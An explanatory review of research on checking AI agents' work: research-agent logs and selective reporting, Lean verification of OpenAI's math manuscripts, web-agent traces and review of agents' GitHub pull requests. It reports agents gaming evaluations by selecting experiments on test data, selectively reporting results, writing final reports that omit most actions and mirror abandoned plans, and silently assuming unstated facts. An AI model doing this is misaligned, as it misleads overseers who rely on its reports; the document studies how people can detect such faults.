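| The AI Scientist v2: best in training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2: worst in training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

In nearly half of the reversed trials, The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment that had done worst on everything except the test. The reversal exaggerates the problem, since an experiment that does well on validation data usually does well on test data too, and the scoring step would then choose the same experiment with or without the test results. The fault also seems easy to fix, because the software around the model shows the test results to the scoring step, and developers could withhold them until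 the end.

### Why the paper cannot reveal selective reporting

Suppose a system tries 20 versions of a method on 100 test items, and none of the versions has learned anything. Each will be right about half the time, but the luckiest of the 20 will typically score about 59%. If the system writes up only that version, the referee reads about one method, tested once, with a score of 59%, which looks like modest progress. The paper could look exactly the same if the system had tried only one method and that method really was right 59% of the time. The referee could tell the two cases apart from the log, which in the first case would list 20 attempts with scores scattered around 50%.

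A suspicious referee might compare the test score with the training and validation scores, since a version that scored well on the test data by chance will usually have done worse on the others. This only works if the paper reports those scores. In the data leakage experiment, The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in any of its 20 runs, and Agent Laboratory reported training accuracy in only five of 20.

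### An audit with and without the log

Luo and colleagues then assembled 200 AI-generated projects for each fault, half of which had the fault. The auditor, Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, received a description of the fault with rules for spotting it, and had to answer yes or no for each project. It saw only the paper and the task description in one condition, and also the log and the code in the other.

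| Fault | Paper alone: faulty projects caught | Paper alone: false alarms | With log and code: faulty projects caught | With log and code: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Average | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The auditor was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is no better than guessing, and 74% of the time with the log and code.

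The study also reports F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged projects that really have the fault, and recall is the share of faulty projects that the auditor flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 rose from 0.48 to 0.75. An auditor that flagged every project here would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67, so the improved score is only 0.08 higher than flagging everything would achieve.

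With the log and code, the auditor flagged faulty projects 2.6 times as often as sound ones. If ten papers in 100 had a given fault, it would flag about eight of them, along with 27 of the 90 sound papers. More than three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. A referee could use the flags to decide where to look, but a journal could not reject papers based on them alone.

### Limits of the audit

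The auditor was a language model, so these figures do not measure how well human referees do with or without a log. A person who knows the field might question a perfect score after reading only the paper, but might get less than the model did from a log thousands of lines long.

Luo and colleagues also had to plant some of the faults. The systems had not leaked test data on their own, so the researchers altered the code of existing projects to mix test data into the training data, and changed the logs to match. They describe no changes to the papers. If the papers stayed the same, an auditor that saw only the paper had no sign of the leak to find, and its poor score on data leakage was almost guaranteed. Selective reporting occurred naturally, so the result for that fault does not have this problem. However, the prompt published for selective reporting ends with a question about data leakage,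 apparently a copying mistake. If the researchers used that version, it may have lowered the auditor's scores.

The log and the code were provided together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Luo and colleagues expect the log to help most with selective reporting and the code with data leakage. That fits how the faults arise, because leakage happens in the code that splits the data, while discarded attempts do not appear in the final code. In real use, an auditor would also have to look for faults that nobody had described to it.

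Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the complete log and code with every paper that an AI system produces. The experiment only moderately supports this, but the requirement would add little work, because the software around the agent can keep the log automatically. The log would have to include every attempt, because if it left out failed runs, reviewers could not detect selective reporting from it any better than from the paper.

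### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released the manuscripts, which an unreleased model had written. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that they fall into 372 groups of results and that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) says that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

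OpenAI's release included little about how the model reached its results. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions ten summaries of the model's reasoning, along with statistics on the problems attempted and the computing power used. The company also shared proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and promised to add more. An earlier release was more thorough. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that when OpenAI announced those solutions in August, each came with a Lean proof and a walkthrough of the reasoning.

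OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the October release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error. It invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on the same construction. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes a warning in the release notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", meaning results without a Lean proof.

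None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians. This is weak evidence for Lean, since about 55% of all the manuscripts had no Lean code and the three shared a single mistake. The way Lean works is a stronger argument for it.

### What Lean checks

Mathematicians usually write the proofs in their papers for experts and skip steps that those readers can fill in. A referee must decide whether each gap is harmless. This is slow, and mathematicians often have to trust results they have not checked. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck", which Lean helps to relieve.

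In Lean, the definitions, the theorem and the proof are all code. A program called the kernel checks that every step of the proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules, and Lean rejects the proof if any step doesn't. A sign error like the one in the withdrawn manuscript would normally stop the proof at the first step that depended on it. Authors can build on Mathlib, a large library of mathematics already written in Lean. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that AI now makes it possible for mathematicians to check their own papers this way, so a referee could reasonably ask for it.

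The kernel cannot determine whether the formal theorem means what the paper's author intended. Lean's home page has a small example that shows how this could go wrong. It defines a prime number by two conditions:

1. The number is greater than 1.
2. No smaller number above 1 divides it.

Lean checks a proof that every number greater than 1 has a prime factor. Suppose the author defined a prime as a number with no divisors strictly between 1 and itself, but forgot to require that it be greater than 1. The number 1 would then count as a prime, because no numbers lie strictly between 1 and 1. Since 1 divides everything, it would be a "prime factor" of every number, and Lean would accept a trivial proof. The theorem would still read "every number greater than 1 has a prime factor", so a reviewer could find the mistake only by reading the definition.

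A formal statement that claims too much is less dangerous than one that claims too little, because it tends to block its own proof. Xena gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Lean accepts it as properly written, but nobody can prove it. A statement that claims too little is easier to prove, which is why the forgotten condition discussed earlier resembles the test that checked only that a date was a string of text.

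### What a person still has to read

A reviewer first has to compare the formal theorem with the one in the paper, because they do not always match. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena found about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. In one case, the paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960. The Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 of the paper, a substantial result but not the conjecture. A reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code proved the conjecture. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, and Xena suspects that the company published before all the Lean work was finished.

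Someone who knows Lean can usually compare the two statements quickly, but some statements depend on very long definitions. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. To be sure the theorem is stated correctly, a person would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Xena's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional entries on the list.

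Xena considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right, because the theorem says that a list of groups is complete. If an entry on the list had a wrong definition, the real group would probably be missing, so the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. This reasoning doesn't rule out a definition so loose that it lets in extra groups, because that would make the theorem easier to prove. Somebody should still read the definitions, though there is good reason to expect them to be right.

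### Running the check again

A statement that a proof was checked in Lean is also only a claim until somebody else runs the check. When Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Xena's author to look at the 13 million lines of code. He put the code in a sandbox, because unknown code could delete files, but his computer ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The code compiled on that machine. Most proofs are far smaller, and a reviewer can run them on an ordinary computer.

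A reviewer should also check what the proof assumes. Authors can add axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, and leave gaps marked as unfinished. One command lists any axioms or gaps that a theorem depends on.

Lean's kernel can have faults too. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that AI agents are good at finding them, and follows two rounds of such discoveries in August. Lean's developers responded by adding four more kernels, and a single command now rechecks a proof with all of them. Claude wrote one of the four under close human supervision and proved it consistent, which rules out programming mistakes that would let it accept a contradiction. Another is a translation of that kernel into Rust, so a fault in the software that runs one version is unlikely to affect the other. A false proof would have to get past every kernel, so for most results a mistake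 in the statement being proved is now a more realistic worry than a mistake in the checking.

### Reconstructing the process or checking the result

A log lets a reviewer reconstruct how a result came about and decide whether the process was sound. If a theorem has a machine-checked proof, the process has no bearing on whether it is true. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, points out that once the statement is correct, only the existence of a proof matters. The proof's contents matter mainly for practical reasons, for instance when somebody changes the software it describes and has to update the proof.

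OpenAI gave its model 4,000 problems. A checked proof for one of them would be valid even if the model had failed on all the others, though the failures would still matter to someone who wants to know how capable the model is. If the problems had been experiments, publishing only the successes would have been selective reporting on a huge scale, because a reader would need to know about the failures to interpret the published results.

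Some of the model's attempts probably ended in flawed proofs, and the ones most likely to be published are those whose mistakes are hardest to see. So when a manuscript has no Lean code, a referee still has to read the argument line by line.

Mathematicians also want more from a proof than correctness. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts results that Lean has verified but calls this an appeal to authority. He does not consider that he knows a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. Few people could meet that standard for 722 manuscripts. But a reader who wants to use the ideas elsewhere needs to understand the argument, and verification by Lean's kernel does not help with that.

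Experimental papers cannot have a proof of this kind, because no one can derive a method's accuracy on real data from axioms. The nearest equivalent is to measure the accuracy again on data that the agent has never seen. This would be easy in Luo and colleagues' task, since anyone who knows the hidden rule can generate new rows of shapes and run the delivered method on them. The method that scored 59% by luck would fall back to about 50%, and a referee could discover this without reading the log. A new measurement would not help if the benchmark was too easy, so the referee would still have to judge the choice of benchmark.

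## Step-by-step records of a web agent's actions

A reviewer can often repeat a web agent's work too, by opening the pages it visited. But people delegate these tasks to save that time, so web agents usually provide a trace of their actions to read instead. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) tested how well this works in three user studies with twelve people each. Participants missed many errors with the standard trace. A redesigned display made them more confident, but they did not catch more wrong answers.

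### What Magentic-UI records

The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that works in a web browser and can also run code and handle files. The user can edit its plan, take over the browser at any point, and must approve actions that can't be undone. Its trace has five parts:

- the plan, which splits the task into steps
- a text description of each action, such as opening a page
- a summary of each group of actions
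- screenshots of the browser, linked to the actions
- a final answer with a short account of the process.

The agent writes all the text, so only the screenshots show what was actually on the page.

### Errors that people missed with the standard trace

In the first study, twelve employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at the same time, so they had to leave the agent alone and come back to it. They asked it to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe site, and work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits.

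One of the nine completed pizza attempts was wrong, as were five of the ten recipe attempts and ten of the twelve aquarium attempts. Participants could step in at any time, so these were joint failures of the person and the agent.

In the failed pizza attempt, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. In most of the failed recipe attempts, the agent reached the heading of the appetiser section but did not scroll down to the recipes.

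In the aquarium task, the agent's most common error was estimating the youth price when it could not find it, which happened in six attempts. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two of the twelve participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. One noticed because of a question from Magentic-UI, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

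For a similar question about the Seattle Children's Museum, the agent consistently assumed the opposite. The museum lists all its prices on one page, while the aquarium requires visitors to tick a box to claim residency. The agent seems to have used whichever prices were easiest to reach. A reviewer could not tell this from the final answer, which is only a sum of money.

The researchers marked generously, accepting the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else. Some questions had no single right answer. For example, the aquarium's prices changed from day to day, and of the three people who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price.

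Every participant in this study had the trace, so the study can't show how much it helped. Participants still accepted wrong results even with a full record. One saw that the agent was not on the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

### A flowchart, citations or a list of requirements

Participants had found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays. All three linked to screenshots with the relevant part highlighted.

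- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation display explained the answer in a short text. Clicking an underlined phrase brought up the supporting screenshot.
- The specification listed what a correct answer had to satisfy and ticked each requirement that the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, for example that a family buying museum passes would bring no guests.

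The researchers made the displays by hand, following the agent's own account. They ticked a requirement in the specification even if the trace wrongly recorded it as met, so the ticks were not an independent check of the agent's work.

Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged finished answers to questions such as which gyms are within five miles of the Mothman Museum in West Virginia. With each display they saw two wrong answers and one right one, and the full trace was always available. They could also reply that there was not enough information, which the researchers counted as correct for some questions.

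| Display | Errors found | Correct verdicts on the right answer | Average time | Average preference (1 = best of four) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes | 2.75 |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes | 2.17 |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes | 2.08 |
| Standard trace | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 3.00 |

The error-finding rates correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct verdicts out of 23. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the flowchart and the specification about one time in seven (p ≈ 0.14). Each display also had its own questions, and the specification's may have been easier. The ranking is therefore tentative, though it fits what participants wrote about their mistakes.

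The standard trace was the least popular display on average, but the eight people who also ranked the displays by how well they would support checking put it first because of its detail. Preferences varied so much that each of the four displays was at least one person's favourite and another's last choice.

Participants spent about as long on the reviews as they had estimated the tasks would take them by hand, between seven and eight minutes, so checking saved little time. However, the review times include thinking aloud and writing an explanation.

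### The combined display and Hedges' g

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace. Each requirement now had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had not found the information, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement took the user to the relevant text and screenshot.

Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the standard trace and four with the new display. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer, could use the web freely, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

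The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in units of the spread of individual results:

g = J × (M_new − M_standard) / SD

Each M is an average, SD is the standard deviation, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for effects tending to look larger in small samples. When people caught an error, they took an average of 229.6 seconds with the new display and 270.8 with the standard trace. The standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds and J was 0.968, so g = 0.968 × (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 = −0.65. The minus sign means people were faster with the new display. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

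| Measure | Standard trace | New display | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts on all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Seconds taken when people caught an error | 271 | 230 | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence when people accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

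The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, a false acceptance rate of 46%. Accuracy rose slightly only because people accepted two right answers that they had rejected when using the standard trace.

The change in confidence ratings was more worrying. With the standard trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were less confident than people who accepted a right one (3.64 against 5.05), so doubt was a useful reason to look again. With the new display, the two groups were almost equally confident (4.82 and 4.71).

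### What samples of twelve can support

The gain in speed could be due to chance, since its interval includes zero. The interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero, and it is based on 11 missed errors with each display. The calculation also treats these judgements as independent, although some may come from the same person, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

The study is also too small to rule out an effect of the display on accuracy. Participants correctly judged 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, which is compatible with a true difference of up to roughly 28 percentage points in either direction. For an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 54% to 64%, the researchers would have needed about 375 judgements of wrong answers with each display, or nearly 190 participants each judging two wrong answers per display.

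Small studies are better at showing how people go wrong, and several participants explained why they had believed a false answer. The participants were all technology workers who had used agents before, and they knew they were supposed to find errors. In everyday use, people would probably check less.

### Why a sensible process persuades people

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues explain the results mainly by how much detail people can use. The full trace contains most of what a reviewer needs, but its volume overwhelms people. A summary is short enough to read, but it can hide faults in how the agent carried out a step. In the recipe task, for example, a summary could accurately include that the agent opened the appetiser section but omit that it never scrolled down.

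Readers who would have taken the same steps treat the plan as a reason to believe the answer. One participant who accepted a wrong answer wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." This may be why people found the fewest errors with the flowchart, which showed little besides the process. But people also struggled with the specification, which left the process out. They went back to the original trace eight times when using it, compared with four times for the flowchart and two for the citations.

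Coding agents' summaries have a similar weakness. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that, across thousands of real sessions, final reports mentioned only about 9% of the agents' actions. It also found that the further an agent had departed from its original plan, the more closely its report resembled that plan.

The researchers acknowledge that the green ticks may have added to the false confidence. Some ticks repeated the agent's mistakes but looked like the result of a check. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) supports this suspicion. In that experiment, source passages and AI-written explanations both made checking faster without reducing overall accuracy, but people missed errors when the explanation also recommended a verdict, as a tick does.

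Showing the case against an answer may work better. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured what share of the answers people accepted was wrong. The share was 41.9% for people who saw the model's reasoning, 43.6% for those who saw a summary of it, and lowest for those who saw arguments both for and against the answer. The list of assumptions in Magentic-UI's new display partly serves this purpose, because it reminds the reader that the agent could have chosen differently.

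### Newer displays

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) presents a tool that shows reviewers of a web agent's work live web pages instead of screenshots. The tool picks out the pages that the answer relied on, restores the agent's search terms and filters, and highlights the evidence. Reviewers have much less to read, because only about three of the twelve steps in an average run mattered for checking the answer. In one case, an agent looking for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit had searched in Highland Park instead. A reviewer could see the wrong location on the page and correct it there.

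Fourteen people each checked four of an agent's answers with HANSEL and four others with an ordinary list of source links. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had to submit the right one. When they succeeded, they took 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it. They were also more confident with HANSEL, rating their confidence 6.05 out of 7 compared with 4.82. Accuracy was 82.1% with HANSEL and 75.0% without, but the difference was not significant. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants found the right one in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without.

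Other new displays have produced larger gains, but on a different task. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people answered multiple-choice questions about coding agents' traces, including some about where an error had occurred. With a visual display called VibeTrace, they got 95% right, compared with 76% with the ordinary log, and took less than half the time. In *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), eight people looked up facts in traces. With the new display, their accuracy rose from 80% to 93%, and they were 38% faster.

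These participants were asked where an error occurred, so they already knew there was one, whereas someone reviewing an agent's answer has to decide whether to look for an error at all. Better displays clearly help people find things in a trace, but there is little evidence yet that they help people recognise a wrong answer.

### Reading the record or checking the result

Many participants in Magentic-UI's third study repeated the task themselves in a browser, which may have made the results for the two displays more similar. Zhang, Hwang and Nam found that in the 42 successful checks without HANSEL, participants left the interface 40 times to look at websites directly, and in about a quarter of those checks they went to the websites first. Some used the trace as instructions for repeating the agent's steps.

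None of these studies gave one group only the trace and another only a browser, so nobody has measured which works better. The individual cases suggest that it depends on the result. A reviewer who looked in the cart would have seen the pizza error immediately, without relying on the log. A claim that something doesn't exist is harder to check. In the third study, one answer was that no Isabelle Adjani film met the user's criteria, but *Nosferatu the Vampyre* did. To find the mistake, a reviewer would have to repeat the search or use the trace to see where the agent had gone wrong.

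The trace is also the best place to find unstated assumptions, such as where the family lived. It matters more when the fault is in the process itself, such as the discarded experiments that Luo and colleagues' auditor looked for in research logs.

Checking the result directly helps only if the check can expose the fault. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes delivered faulty code that passed the supplied tests. The fault remained in 43 of the 71 tasks where this happened, and in 34 of those 43 the participant rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

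Participants ran checks beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 these were only generic, such as rerunning the example provided or asking the agent to review its own code. In 35 tasks they produced evidence that revealed the fault, and they fixed it in 26 of these. People who fixed a fault spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who did not.

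One faulty program was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not have revealed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. Similarly, a reviewer could have caught the agent's most common error with the aquarium passes by looking for the youth price on the aquarium's own website, without reading the trace.

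## Agents' pull requests on GitHub and how developers review them

The people in those experiments knew they were there to look for errors, but in everyday work a maintainer can merge an agent's pull request without opening the diff. Researchers study what developers do in practice mainly through AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub. The 2026 version lists 932,791 pull requests by five agents (OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) in 116,211 repositories, according to *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026). Many studies use a smaller set with fuller records, containing 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 of the more popular repositories.

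With these records and GitHub's own, researchers can see each diff, description and comment, the results of automatic checks, and whether anyone merged the change. They cannot see whether a maintainer read the code without commenting, ran it locally or discussed it in a chat channel. Authorship is also unclear, because people edit agents' code before submitting it, and some pull requests that appear to be written by people contain AI-written code.

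### Why a merge does not show that the code is right

Merge rates are a poor measure of correctness. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 717 closed pull requests by agents to find the reason for each decision. Only 35.7% of the 353 rejected pull requests showed a clear failure by the agent, such as a failing test or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplicating or being overtaken by other work. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason. Even if bad code explains all of those, nearly a third of the rejections had nothing to do with code quality.

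Merges are just as hard to interpret. Of the 364 merged pull requests, 79.1% showed no sign that a reviewer had asked for a revision or changed the code. The agent may have got these right the first time, or nobody may have looked closely. In 7.7% the agent revised its work after feedback, and in another 7.7% the reviewers made changes themselves. Peralta and colleagues found that these interventions mostly dealt with missing tests, settings for the automatic checks and project conventions.

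The merge rate also depends on the project. Dautovi and Wu matched 1,454 of 3,648 pull requests by agents with a similar human pull request from the same repository. Maintainers merged 55.8% of the matched group and 79.4% of the rest. Many of the rest probably come from projects where one developer runs the agent and merges its work. Codex wrote 78.5% of the unmatched pull requests but only 29.5% of the matched ones, so a ranking of agents by merge rate would partly reflect which projects use them.

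### How much of the human review is evaluation

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular repositories and found that 61.4% had no recorded review. AI agents alone reviewed about 23%, and people visibly took part in reviewing only 15.9%. Someone must have read some of the unreviewed changes without leaving a record, but the researchers could not count them.

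Duma and colleagues sorted 11,118 human comments with a program that looks for set phrases. Commands to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, made up 28.4%, and messages to other automatic tools made up 7.1%. The other 64.5% were classed as human review, which also includes remarks like "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me). The researchers had tried to separate those remarks from real criticism, but their annotators disagreed too often. The share of comments that evaluate the code is therefore below 64.5%, unless some of the commands also count as evaluation, since a request to fix a failing test may well come from someone who has read the diff carefully.

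The comparison with human pull requests is more informative, because it uses repositories that have both kinds.

| In the same repositories | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Any recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Visible human participation | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Reviewed by people only, as a share of those reviewed | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Human comments that instruct an AI agent | 25.9% | 1.6% |
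| Human comments in the "human review" class | 65.5% | 93.6% |

People took part in reviews of agents' and humans' pull requests equally often, but they left about 43 "human review" comments per 100 agent pull requests, compared with 74 per 100 human ones. The study did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, which may explain some of the gap.

### VeeReview: does the evidence fit the change?

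A comment count does not show whether a reviewer had useful evidence. Dautovi and Wu built VeeReview to classify whether a pull request comes with the kind of checking its change needs. They borrowed the idea from the V-model, an old engineering scheme that pairs each level of design with a test at the same level. For example, a change to how two parts of a program communicate needs a test that runs both parts together.

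For each of four pairs of work and matching check, VeeReview classifies a pull request as containing the work, the check, both or neither. It labels a pair "build-only" if the pull request contains only the work. A language model, Qwen3-32B, classifies three of the pairs and must cite files that are in the pull request. For the fourth, unit tests, a fixed rule checks for a new test in the diff or an existing test file with a related name.

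Suppose a pull request fixes a bug in one function, links to the user's complaint and adds no test. The complaint counts as a stated requirement, but VeeReview still requires evidence that the problem is fixed. An existing test file with a suitable name would satisfy the rule for unit tests, even if that test never runs the repaired function.

| What the change involves | Matching check | Check missing, agents | Check missing, people | Agreement with human labels |
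|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stated requirement | Evidence that the change meets it | 64.8% | 74.0% | 4% |
| Behaviour of the whole system | A test from end to end | 56.8% | 70.1% | 32% |
| A connection between parts | A test of the parts together | 61.2% | 64.5% | 60% |
| Logic inside one part | A unit test | 42.3% | 48.4% | 44% |

The results in the last column are a reason to distrust the other columns. Two people independently labelled 25 pull requests, then settled their differences with the first author. Before the study, the researchers had required VeeReview to agree with human labels at least 80% of the time on every pair, but it fell below 80% on all four pairs.

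The raters also disagreed with each other. The usual measure of this is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of labels on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Dautovi and Wu had set a minimum kappa of 0.61 but got 0.154, so part of VeeReview's poor result may be due to unreliable labels. If two people can disagree about whether a pull request's evidence fits, a project that wants such evidence probably has to specify what it will accept.

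VeeReview found that agents omitted the matching check less often than people on all four pairs, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, though the difference for connections between parts was not statistically significant. Agents may have checked their work better, but presentation could also explain the result, because a language model may give credit for a tidy, well-linked description. Agents' pull requests linked to an issue in 29.7% of cases, against 11.6% for human ones, and changed tests more often (32.5% against 23.7%).

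For the three kinds of pair that the model judged, the share with both the work and its check was 16 to 18 percentage points higher for agents. For unit tests, where the rule ignores the description, it was only 6.1 points higher. Adjusting for issue links, tests and size reduced the model's gaps to between 6.8 and 10.8 points and removed the rule's gap (−1.2 points, with an interval from −3.9 to 2.4). However, the adjustment for tests overlaps with the rule, which looks partly for new tests. Measured against the labels that the raters settled on, VeeReview's mistakes would favour agents by about 20 points, more than any of the gaps, but they would not favour agents at all against one rater's original labels.

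So the study cannot show whether agents or people supply better evidence, but it does give reviewers a reason to open the files that a description mentions. The model's explanations were unreliable even on simple facts. In 21 of the 77 cases where it wrote that no test had been added, the diff contained a test file.

### Whether agents' tests run the changed code

A new test in the diff is reassuring only if it runs the code that changed. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*. They used diff coverage:

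diff coverage = changed lines that the tests run / changed lines that could run

For each merged pull request that changed both code and tests, researchers ran the project's whole test suite twice, once with the test changes and once without. The difference in the share of changed lines run is the coverage that the pull request's own tests added. If the existing tests run 6 of 10 changed lines and the full set runs 9, the gain is 30 percentage points.

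Tests in the pull requests raised coverage in 23 of 64 Java cases (35.9%) and 136 of 605 Python cases (22.5%). Average coverage rose from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python.

The overall Java figure understates how often the agents' tests helped when there was room for improvement. The published percentages imply that existing tests already ran every changed line in 27 of the 64 cases. In the other 37, the agents' tests ran more of the changed lines 62% of the time. Full coverage by existing tests explains little of the Python result, because it occurred in only about 8% of cases. In roughly three-quarters of the Python cases without a gain, the agent had added new tests, but they ran none of the changed lines that the existing tests had missed. A reviewer who saw new tests and passing checks would have had no evidence about those lines.

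Coverage rose most for new features. In Java it went from 39.7% to 87.0%, though on only 17 pull requests. Error-handling code had the worst coverage in both languages. Tests missed 86% of its changed lines in Java, out of only 43 lines, and 81% in Python. Error handling is a sensible place for reviewers to try their own input, since a demonstration of the feature working would normally skip it too.

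Many pull requests had no new tests to measure. Of the 4,387 in the study that changed working code, 50.4% left the tests alone.

These figures have no human baseline. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) provides one for Java, using 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 repositories. Overall, pull requests with and without agents changed tests almost equally often (60.1% and 59.4%), but among pull requests of the same size in the same repository, the odds of changing tests were 1.65 times as high when an agent took part. In the 95 repositories that the researchers could build, they detected no difference in how well tests covered the changed code. Thin coverage seems to be a common fault in software, at least in Java, rather than one that agents introduced.

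Running a line of code is also a weak standard for a test, as the date test that accepted any string shows. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) examines what tests check, comparing about 180,000 test files from agents' pull requests with 25,000 from people's. It classes an assertion as strong if, for example, it compares a result with a specific value, and as weak if it only checks that a result exists. The share of strong assertions was similar, at 85.4% for agents and 88.1% for people. Agents tested about twice as many kinds of awkward input, such as zero or an empty list (0.62 per file against 0.32).

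They also contained more patterns that can make a test pass on one run and fail on another. Opening a file counts as such a pattern, so the count measures risk rather than the number of unstable tests. More importantly, this kind of analysis cannot show whether a test's expected value is right.

### What reviewers ask for

Reviewers say they want more than passing tests. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners with code review experience, using the same questions for human-written and AI-written pull requests.

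| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high trust at the start | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Low or very low trust at the start | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| Approves mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Blocks the change if doubts remain and time runs out | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Stops the review if it is unclear who owns the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Fewer people accepted test coverage as enough evidence when AI had written the code. People gave more priority to inspecting the tests, running the change on their own machine and checking how it fits the project. More people also said they would rewrite part of any difficult logic to see whether they got the same result. Rewriting it would be a good independent check, but it would use up some of the time the agent saved.

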